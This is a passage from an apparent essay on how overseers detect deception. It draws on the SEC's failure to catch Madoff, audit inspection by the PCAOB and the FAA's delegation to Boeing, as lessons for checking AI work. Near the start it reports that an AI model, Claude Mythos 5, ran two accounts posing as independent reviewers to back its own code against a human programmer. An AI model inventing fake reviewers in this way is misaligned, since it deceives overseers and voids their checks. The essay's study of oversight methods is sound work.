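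Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found a biased method of assigning patients to treatments far more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, although reviewers on average found only about 30% of the major errors. An attacker will look for flaws that reviewers rarely find, so the last column of the table is probably the safest guide to deliberate sabotage. Several copies of one AI model may be especially likely to miss the same flaws.

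Adding a different method of checking can help more than adding people who use the same one. When researchers searched a medical records system for security holes with two kinds of manual attack and two kinds of automated tool, each method found holes that the other three missed. One person found the backdoor in XZ Utils through timing measurements, though many people could have read the code without finding it.

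The reviewers also have to be real. Two accounts that looked like separate programmers disagreed with Demir, and one claimed to have reviewed the code independently. If they had been separate people, their agreement would have been some evidence that he was wrong, but Mythos 5 controlled both accounts, so the second opinion added none.

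## The Securities and Exchange Commission and Bernard Madoff

Claude Mythos 5 invented a second reviewer to vouch for its own code. Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker and fund manager, got past the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a similar way, because SEC staff kept relying on him for the evidence they needed to check him. The SEC regulates American investment firms and can demand records from them.

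Madoff ran a *Ponzi scheme*, a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones and passes it off as profit. His clients received statements listing billions of dollars' worth of shares that he had never bought. The scheme lasted until he confessed in December 2008. Senator Christopher Dodd put the theft at $50 billion in *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), the record of a Senate Banking Committee hearing on the case.

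H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, investigated how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and took testimony from or interviewed 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and two 2001 articles that questioned his returns. The SEC's three examinations (inspections of a firm's books and practices) and two enforcement investigations all failed to find the fraud. Kotz found no evidence that ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work, or that senior officials had interfered.

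### Five inquiries

The first complaint, in 1992, was about an associate of Madoff who offered customers "100%" safe investments. The SEC suspected the associate of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that all the money had gone to Madoff. It made sure the customers were repaid and left Madoff alone. According to Kotz, staff seem not to have considered that Madoff might have repaid the customers with other clients' money, as in a Ponzi scheme.

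In May 2003, a hedge fund manager told the SEC that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's results and that his returns had shown no relation to the stock market for over ten years. In April 2004, SEC examiners in New York found emails in which employees of another investment firm concluded that Madoff must be misrepresenting his trading. The complaint led to an examination run from Washington, which started more than six months later. The emails led to one run from New York, which started eight months after they were found. Consultants hired by Kotz reviewed both examinations in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009; OCIE was the SEC's examinations office). Neither team knew about the other until Madoff told the New York examiners in May 2005.

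Both teams were inexperienced. Kotz's consultants found that the teams lacked expertise in recognising signs of fraud and worked unsupervised for significant parts of their time at Madoff's firm. The SEC employed people who knew how to verify investment returns and confirm that a client's assets existed, but these people worked in a different group and neither team asked for their help.

The Washington group chose to look for *front-running* because it knew that subject best. A broker who front-runs learns that a customer is about to place a large order, buys the same shares first, and sells them after the order has pushed up the price. Madoff also ran a large, well-known business trading shares for other firms' customers, so he could have seen their orders coming, which would have explained his steady profits. The New York team looked for front-running too, and for "cherry-picking", in which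 a manager assigns the winning trades to favoured accounts. Both theories depended on Madoff actually trading, which neither complaint had assumed. The hedge fund manager's complaint did not mention front-running.

The examiners noticed that Madoff's answers were inconsistent. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". One examiner wondered who could be on the other side of his options trades. Madoff replied that he had stopped using options for his strategy in January 2004, and the team dropped the question. Yet the emails and both articles described a strategy that depended on options. Managers had delayed the examination to get an examiner who was supposed to understand options. When the team could not work out how Madoff carried out his trades, it asked him and accepted an answer that one examiner called "somewhat vague".

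Madoff also tried to influence the examiners in person. Kotz told the senators that Madoff sat with junior staff for hours, dropped names, and said he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. He became aggressive when they asked for documents he did not want to give them, and tried to steer them towards investigating front-running. Their supervisors gave them little support, and one ended the work early because it was time to start the next examination.

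In June 2005, a New York examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running. The examiner suspected, without any analysis, that Madoff had unusually good information from European brokers. The team closed the examination without finding out how Madoff made his returns, as its supervisor later admitted. The Washington team had already moved to another project and never finished its work.

The SEC's five inquiries protected it far less than five independent reviews would have, because they all relied on Madoff's word about what he was lying about. Earlier inquiries also made later ones less suspicious. When the final investigation began, an enforcement official, whose testimony the SEC released, knew that examiners had looked into "the same allegations" the previous summer and had not referred them for enforcement.

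### A warning that New York could not assess

That investigation followed an October 2005 complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Its author, Harry Markopolos, had been chief investment officer at another firm and had sent the SEC earlier versions in 2000 and 2001. He listed about 30 warning signs and considered two explanations, a Ponzi scheme, which he thought "highly likely", and front-running, which he thought unlikely.

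The SEC's Boston office understood the complaint and wanted an investigation. It passed the case to New York because Madoff was based there, and the head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart to say it was important. The New York enforcement staff were relatively inexperienced, did not understand the analysis, and doubted it almost from the start. According to Kotz, they spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors' disclosures were adequate. They also turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence.

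The SEC staff could not judge Markopolos's argument, so they relied on their opinion of him. Kotz told the senators that they discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and because he had mentioned a bounty, which made him look as if he was only after money. Their reasoning about the bounty was careless, because Markopolos could have claimed one for exposing front-running but not for exposing a Ponzi scheme. If he had only wanted money, he would have pushed the front-running theory.

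An overseer who cannot follow a dispute between two experts will be tempted to believe the more respectable one. Madoff had sat on SEC advisory committees, while Markopolos was a stranger with a grievance. SEC staff could still have used Markopolos's complaint to decide what to check. His main conclusion was that Madoff's profits were false, and staff could have tested it against other firms' records without judging which man understood options better.

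A similar failure involved Allen Stanford, whose offshore bank sold certificates of deposit with suspiciously high and steady returns. In July 2005, the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the brokerage industry's own regulator, now called FINRA, a five-page letter explaining why the bank's investments could not have produced those returns. By its own account, FINRA did not investigate whether the certificates were fraudulent until January 2008. The letter came from a government agency, so distrust of outsiders can't fully explain such failures.

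### What needed expertise and what did not

Some of the evidence against Madoff required expert knowledge. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit his losses with options on an index of 100 such companies. (An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a set price.) In its emails, the investment firm explained that protecting billions of dollars of shares would take more options than the exchange traded, and that Madoff could not plausibly have found anyone to sell him that many privately. To follow this, an examiner had to know how the strategy worked, how many options the exchange traded and who else might sell them.

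Experts outside the SEC came to suspect Madoff without any power to demand records. Kotz found that many private firms had looked into Madoff's business and concluded that investing with him was unwise. But they could not confirm their suspicions. The SEC Office of Inspector General points out that Madoff's investors and their auditors had no access to the central trading records, while the SEC did.

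An examiner could have exposed Madoff by checking his claimed holdings with the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records the shares that each brokerage firm holds on any given day. Madoff, rather than a separate bank, was responsible for holding his clients' shares, so any American shares he had bought for them should have appeared in his firm's DTC account. The examiner could have added up the shares listed on a client's statement for one day and compared the total with DTC's figure.

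Kotz's consultants compared Madoff's paperwork for one client fund with DTC's records for 26 January 2005, using shares in 14 large companies. The paperwork showed that the fund held 35,682,300 shares, almost 400 times the 90,200 that DTC's records showed for Madoff's entire firm. Most of those 90,200 probably belonged to his other business. The consultants also took another client's statements from the SEC's own examination files and compared them with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to the market. For every stock and every day they checked, the statements showed between 2 and 12 times as much trading as the whole firm had reported.

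An examiner can see that 90,200 is less than 35 million without understanding options, but someone has to know that DTC exists and what its records should show. The review found that both teams misunderstood how Madoff's trades were supposed to pass from buyer to seller. An independent check can still greatly reduce the need for experts, because one expert can design it and many less expert people can carry it out.

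SEC staff came close to making such a check several times.

| Inquiry | Outside source | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, 1992 | DTC | Obtained DTC's records from Madoff |
| Washington examination, 2004 | NASD, the industry regulator that became FINRA | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| New York examination, 2005 | Barclays, a bank Madoff said he used | Heard that his account had no recent activity and did not follow up |
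| New York investigation, from 2006 | NASD | Heard that he held no options on a certain date and took no further steps |
| New York investigation, from 2006 | European firms he said he traded with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

In 1992, SEC staff asked for Depository Trust Company records but got them from Madoff instead of the company, so they were not an independent check. H. David Kotz, the SEC inspector general who later reviewed the case, thinks there was an "excellent chance" that asking the company directly would have uncovered the fraud that year.

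The Washington team expected the data to take too long to review, so it did not send its letter. But it needed that data even for its narrower purpose, because determining whether a broker traded ahead of his customers requires knowing when he traded.

In the two later cases, staff received independent evidence and did nothing with it. Barclays' reply was less damning than it looks in hindsight, because the bank said that Madoff had only recently opened the account and that its British affiliate had a trading relationship with one of his companies. The obvious next step was to ask the affiliate, but nobody did. The official who received the reply did not think it needed follow-up, and the examiners under that official testified that they never saw it. An overseer who lacks expertise therefore needs to decide before making a check what answer would be alarming and what to do if it arrives.

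### How easy the check really was

When Dodd asked whether a single phone call or letter would have exposed Madoff, Kotz agreed that it would. His consultants concluded, a little more cautiously, that the comparison would have raised a serious warning sign, which "with further inquiry" would probably have led to the discovery of the fraud.

Madoff would have had excuses, but each one would have given the examiner another outside source to ask. For example, he told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, so he might have claimed that the shares were there. The consultants thought this implausible because so few American shares changed hands at those hours, but knowing that also takes expertise. A less expert examiner could have asked Madoff which European firms had sold him the shares and then contacted them.

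The choice of date mattered too. On some days, Madoff claimed to have sold all of one fund's shares and bought US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. Both American and foreign institutions can hold these bills, so an examiner would have struggled to obtain a complete total. The hedge fund manager had found it odd that Madoff's accounts held only cash at the end of each month. An examiner who checked a month-end date might have found no shares to compare.

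Madoff's options trading was even harder to check, and the consultants could not verify it because their data were incomplete. A witness whose testimony the SEC released was asked what records could confirm private options deals with small European banks, and called it "not a simple question". Asking about the shares was a much easier test, although the complaints had made the options sound more suspicious.

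### The cost of checking honest firms

The SEC's examiners had to choose which firms to check without knowing, as we do now, that Madoff's was a fraud. Robert Khuzami and John Walsh, who ran the agency's enforcement and examination divisions, said in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure* (2009) that it had about 790 examination staff for roughly 11,300 investment advisers and 5,000 brokerage firms, and received hundreds of thousands of tips and complaints a year. Kotz studied the complaints about Madoff but did not count equally detailed complaints about honest firms, so his work does not show how strong a sign of fraud such a complaint is.

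Suppose one person needs three days to obtain outside records for a firm and compare a sample with its clients' statements. Checking all 16,300 firms every year would take about 49,000 working days, or around 220 full-time staff, which is more than a quarter of the SEC's examiners at the time. If the SEC made the check only after a specific allegation of fraud, and received 200 of these a year, fewer than three people could do the work. These numbers are invented apart from the counts of firms and staff, but they show why the hindsight objection is much stronger against checking everybody than against checking Madoff. The SEC had already picked him out and spent months on him, so sending one more letter would have added little work.

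Asking DTC would also have done little harm to honest firms, since the firm under examination need not hear of the request. Contacting a firm's clients is riskier because they may become alarmed and withdraw their money. A New York supervisor told examiners not to approach the funds that invested with Madoff, apparently partly because he feared a lawsuit if the funds pulled out. An overseer can reduce this problem by starting with sources it can question without alarming anyone.

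Honest firms might also face false alarms. An honest manager may keep shares abroad, and the trading databases contained duplicate records that examiners would have had to remove. The consultants did not test how often an honest firm's figures would fail to match. A small discrepancy might therefore mean little, but figures that differed by a factor of almost 400 would be hard to explain away.

Kotz's answer to the worry about paperwork depends on hindsight. He told the senators that examiners would have received very little data, because Madoff was not making the trades. The examiners could not have known this beforehand, and Madoff's other business did trade. A better answer is that they could have asked for less data, since the consultants' DTC comparison needed only 14 shares and one day.

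Because the SEC omitted the check, its examinations were in one respect worse than none. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. People who believed the agency had looked for fraud took its failure to find any as evidence that he was honest, although nobody had tested whether the shares existed.

### What the SEC changed

The review for the Inspector General made 37 recommendations, and the examinations office accepted them all. One was that examiners should verify a sample of trades or balances with outsiders whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. That rule would have covered Madoff, but not a fraudster nobody had complained about. Khuzami and Walsh went further and told the Senate that examiners now had to use outside verification routinely. The SEC had also proposed requiring advisers who control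 their clients' assets to pay an independent accountant to make an unannounced check each year that the assets exist.

Other changes dealt with the examiners' inexperience and isolation. The SEC began hiring specialists in trading and accounting, and a third of its examiners enrolled in a course for fraud investigators. It started building a central system for tips so that staff could connect complaints about the same firm. Junior examiners got a hotline to a senior lawyer they could call when a firm tried to obstruct or intimidate them.

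Khuzami and Walsh reported that the enforcement division filed 458 cases from late January to early September 2009, compared with 359 in the same period of 2008. Of the 458 cases, 45 involved Ponzi schemes or similar payments, which they called a significant increase. But the SEC was not necessarily catching a larger share of frauds. There may have been more to find, because a Ponzi scheme runs out of money when enough investors ask for their money back, as many did during the financial crisis. Some of the reforms were also only months old, and others had not yet begun.

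The SEC had misjudged its own work before. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a law firm's summary of Kotz's findings, reports that one examiner was promoted for his work on the Madoff examination. A lawyer on the enforcement investigation received the SEC's highest performance rating, partly for her ability to "understand and analyze the complex issues" of the case. Her managers could see that she had worked hard on a difficult subject, but they had no way to tell that her conclusion was wrong until Madoff confessed.

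In a less prominent recommendation, the consultants proposed that all examiners take practical exercises every year to show where they needed more training. If the exercises included made-up firms with known frauds in their records, they would work as a planted-flaw test. The SEC could then measure how many of the frauds its examiners found, without waiting for a fraudster to confess, as Madoff did.

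## Financial auditors and the regulator that inspects them

SEC examiners visit most investment firms only occasionally. But a company that sells shares to the American public must hire an external auditor, an independent accounting firm, to check its accounts every year. The auditor tests samples of the company's transactions and balances, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead investors.

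Auditors usually understand accounting as well as the people whose books they check, so their main disadvantage is having less information. Managers know whether a big order came with a secret promise to take the goods back, and they control most of the records that the auditor sees. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) quotes the head of a large accounting firm as saying that an audit is "based on information that the company itself provides". Auditors can check some figures independently with a client's bank or customers, but not all of them.

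### How frauds first come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Most of the fraudsters tampered with the evidence. They forged paper documents in 39% of cases, altered genuine ones in 33%, and hid nothing in only 11%.

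A tip was the first sign of fraud in 43% of cases. Internal auditors found 15%, managers reviewing their staff's work found 13%, and external auditors found only 2%. More frauds came to light by accident than through an external audit. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds, more than internal and external auditors found together.

These percentages are shares of discovered frauds, not detection rates. Suppose organisations discover 1,000 frauds, including 430 through tips and 20 through external audits. ACFE would report 43% for tips and 2% for external audits, however many frauds went undiscovered. If there were 10,000 frauds in total, the detection rates would be 4.3% and 0.2%. If there were only 1,250, they would be 34% and 1.6%. ACFE also records only how a fraud first came to light, so the external-audit figure excludes frauds that an auditor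 would have found a month later.

The 2% figure is also a poor measure of external auditors because most of these frauds were not the kind that auditors look for. About 90% of cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's property, with a median loss of $100,000, which would hardly show in a large company's accounts. Only 6% involved falsified accounts, with a median loss of $1 million. The frauds that external auditors found were unusually large, with a median loss of more than $300,000.

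### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Dyck and colleagues studied cases closer to the external auditor's job. They started with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets and removed the weak ones, which left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. Nearly all of these cases were settled with no admission of guilt. For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

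In 64 cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists. Auditors also had little chance of finding some of the frauds, because in about a third of the cases the company had hidden some other offence from its investors, such as fixing prices with a competitor.

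Employees have an advantage over outside overseers because they can come across a fraud in their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds can go ahead without several employees knowing. But among the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. More than a third of employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous.

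Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The rewards matter most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare than in other industries.

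Auditors also have inside information, but little incentive to use it against a client. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came to light some other way. The auditors who exposed a fraud did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. After a series of scandals and new rules in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. The numbers are small, but auditors cannot have become four times as skilled in so short a time, so they had probably become more afraid of staying silent.

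With a tip about where to look, an overseer doesn't have to search a whole company for fraud. Somebody still has to check the tip, and the SEC failed to properly check the complaints about Madoff. A weak AI auditor could get the same help only if another model or a person had information about the misconduct and would report it.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Neither study could count frauds that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many there were using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms.

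Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies were also Andersen clients and had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and the companies' own directors also examined these former Andersen clients unusually closely. If the former clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra misconduct found among them would show how much normally stays hidden.

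The method rests on a simple equation:

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × detection rate

Researchers can see only the share of companies caught committing fraud. But if fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, dividing the share caught among other companies by the share caught among Andersen's former clients cancels out the unknown share committing fraud. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, this ratio is the normal detection rate.

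Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their published ratios imply these numbers for the two measures they trusted most:

| | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |

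Combining the two gave a best estimate of 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). From this, they estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit fraud in an average year.

The evidence suggests that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. If they had been more dishonest, the real detection rate would be higher than 33%. Before the collapse, they did no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. From 2004 to 2006, investigators found misconduct at broadly similar rates in both groups. This also suggests that the scrutiny did more than uncover misconduct earlier than it would otherwise have been found, since Andersen's former clients would then have had less left to find.

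The scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which would make the real detection rate lower. The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. It was 47% for shareholder lawsuits and 52% for SEC enforcement cases, and a company that corrects its accounts has not necessarily lied. "One-third" is therefore a rough figure, but it is much better than a count of known frauds with no estimate of the undetected ones.

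Combining the two studies gives a very crude detection rate for auditors. If about a third of frauds are exposed, and auditors are the first to expose about a tenth of those, auditors expose roughly 3% of all frauds at large companies. This rate understates auditors' value because it leaves out the false figures they make clients correct before publication and the frauds managers decide not to commit because they expect an audit.

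### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read parts of the files. They record a serious deficiency ("Part I.A" in PCAOB terms) when they believe the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion.

The inspectors know even less about the company than the auditor does. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) says that inspectors have only the company's public statements and the auditor's files. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether its accounts were wrong. In one audit, they found that Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue, but the revenue figure may still have been correct.

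Serious deficiencies rarely lead to corrected accounts. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the audit profession, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a correction. The deficiency rate measures how well auditors did their work, not how many frauds they missed.

That rate has fallen sharply, according to figures in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

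| Inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

### Better audits or weaker inspections

The PCAOB published the 2025 results in August 2026. The next month, George Kramer, who had spent 12 years in its legal office, questioned them on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He put the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. He calculated that the rate would have been about 17%, rather than 8%, if it had kept falling at its earlier pace.

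Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. He also found the report dates odd. The Big Four reports for 2024 all carried the same date, but those for 2025 carried three dates over nine weeks, with EY's last. Firms see a draft and can challenge its findings, so he thinks the new board may have removed some findings. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, whose rate fell the most. Kramer admits that his theory builds one speculation on another, but thinks it even more speculative to credit the whole fall to better audits.

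The firms say their audits improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Very low rates have also occurred before, such as Deloitte's 4% in 2020.

The timing also counts against part of Kramer's theory. The new chair took office in February 2026, after the 2025 inspections, as Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* points out. The acting chair, George Botic, was already reporting fewer serious deficiencies in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). By December, people familiar with the inspections expected EY's deficiency rate to be 9% or lower, which is at most six of the 64 audits inspected. The final report listed three. If those people were right, the new board could have removed no more than three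 of EY's audits.

But the inspectors may have become more lenient during 2025. The previous chair was forced out that July, and the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Disciplinary cases are weak evidence about inspections, which are a separate process, and most of the 37 came before the chair left.

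Comparisons with other auditors do not show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Results also improved at BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the Big Four, but more lenient inspectors might have helped every firm. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024. American auditors may have done better than those elsewhere, or American inspectors may have inspected less thoroughly.

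The firms may also have learned what inspectors want to see. Going Concern jokes that the firms are back on track with the PCAOB's "checklist of checklists". If so, their files could contain fewer deficiencies even if their auditors were no better at finding false accounts.

### Why the PCAOB's own findings cannot settle it

The PCAOB has the same problem that Dyck and colleagues faced with fraud, because it sees only the deficiencies its inspectors find. Suppose that 25% of the audits it examined in 2024 were seriously deficient and inspectors recognised 80% of those. That would produce the 20% rate they reported. The 8% rate they reported in 2025 could mean that only 10% of audits were deficient and inspectors still recognised 80% of them, or that 25% were still deficient and inspectors recognised only 32%.

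According to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026), PCAOB staff published a report in October 2026 that described continued improvement across a broad range of firms. The report partly answers Kramer's complaint that the PCAOB was silent about the improvement. But because it is based on the same inspections, it cannot show whether the inspectors were as strict as before.

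The sample of audits also changes from year to year. Inspectors choose most of them because they look risky, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable across years. At Deloitte, the method of selection hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, with 48 audits chosen for their risk and 12 at random in each year. But inspectors may have judged risk differently or examined easier parts of the files. Comparisons may soon become even harder, because the PCAOB's new chair plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

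Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors for the draft findings, and that Congress question the firms and regulators. The drafts would show whether anyone had removed findings, but not whether inspectors had missed or ignored deficiencies.

A better test would be for outside experts to re-inspect a random sample of files from 2023 and 2025 without knowing what the PCAOB had found. If they found as many deficiencies in the 2025 files as in the 2023 files, inspection had probably weakened. The PCAOB could also run a planted-flaw test by giving current inspectors disguised copies of old files with known deficiencies. Outsiders would struggle to run either test without the PCAOB's help, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

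## Regulators inspecting engineering firms: Boeing and Volkswagen

The PCAOB's inspectors judge an audit mostly from the auditor's own files. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new American airliner, depends even more on the companies it oversees, because their employees also do most of the inspecting. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Both crashes involved flight-control software that key FAA engineers had not properly understood when the agency approved the aircraft.

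Volkswagen also misled its regulators for years, but a university team with three cars and about $50,000 found the evidence that exposed it.

### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA set up the current system in 2005. Under this system, an authorised company runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but their job was to decide on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met the safety rules.

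The work is divided into certification plans for different parts of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers produce evidence that a part meets the rules, and either the FAA or an authorized representative decides whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA is supposed to delegate that decision for familiar, low-risk designs and keep it for anything new or critical to safety.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification to Boeing as the work went on. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* gives the timeline's final figure.

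| Date | Certification plans delegated to Boeing |
|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 (32%) |
| November 2016 | 79 of 91 (87%) |
| March 2017, when the FAA approved the aircraft | 91 of 91 (100%) |

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of whom were new engineers with little certification experience.

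### The software that moved the tail

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor's reading was falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly, as happened in both crashes. In the first crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS, for a US Air Force tanker, that used two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

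Boeing originally meant MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and its internal engineering documents limited the system to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so four seconds of movement would come to a little over one degree, which pilots should have been able to overcome. At the same rate, the full movement of 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face all 2.5 degrees.

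Boeing had evidence that some pilots might be that slow. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this internally but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support that guidance and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

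### What Boeing told the FAA

In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser automatically. The description was technically accurate but made MCAS sound less important. An authorized representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

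The FAA at first kept control of the two safety assessments that covered MCAS. Boeing submitted one in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its final approval to Boeing. In January 2017, the FAA rejected a version of the other because it needed corrections, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA had chosen the right documents to examine, but it gave up the final decision on both shortly before it certified the aircraft in March.

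Reading Boeing's certification documents more carefully might not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents would not have made FAA staff aware of how far MCAS could move the stabiliser or which signals it used. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS over several documents and had not updated some of them to cover lower speeds. According to The Columbian, the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment told the inspector general that when he recommended delegating the approval, he did not know MCAS had been made more powerful.

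AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the change to MCAS, but important certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training had not. Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as originally designed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about that morning's decision.

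Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name, described it as new, and explained that it now worked at lower speeds. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information, but faults the way Boeing presented it. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the international panel and the inspector general also found that the FAA had an incomplete picture. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes the inspector general's final report, which traces this partly to the FAA's practice of letting the manufacturer say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one.

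In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA quickly learned much of what it had been missing once it started asking questions. In January 2019, after the first crash, it held detailed meetings with Boeing, and several FAA engineers said they saw for the first time how MCAS worked as a whole. But the FAA still did not act in time. It had been checking whether Boeing complied with the rules, and a compliant aircraft could still be dangerous. Its draft review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no violation of the rules, and managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed in March.

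### The case for delegation

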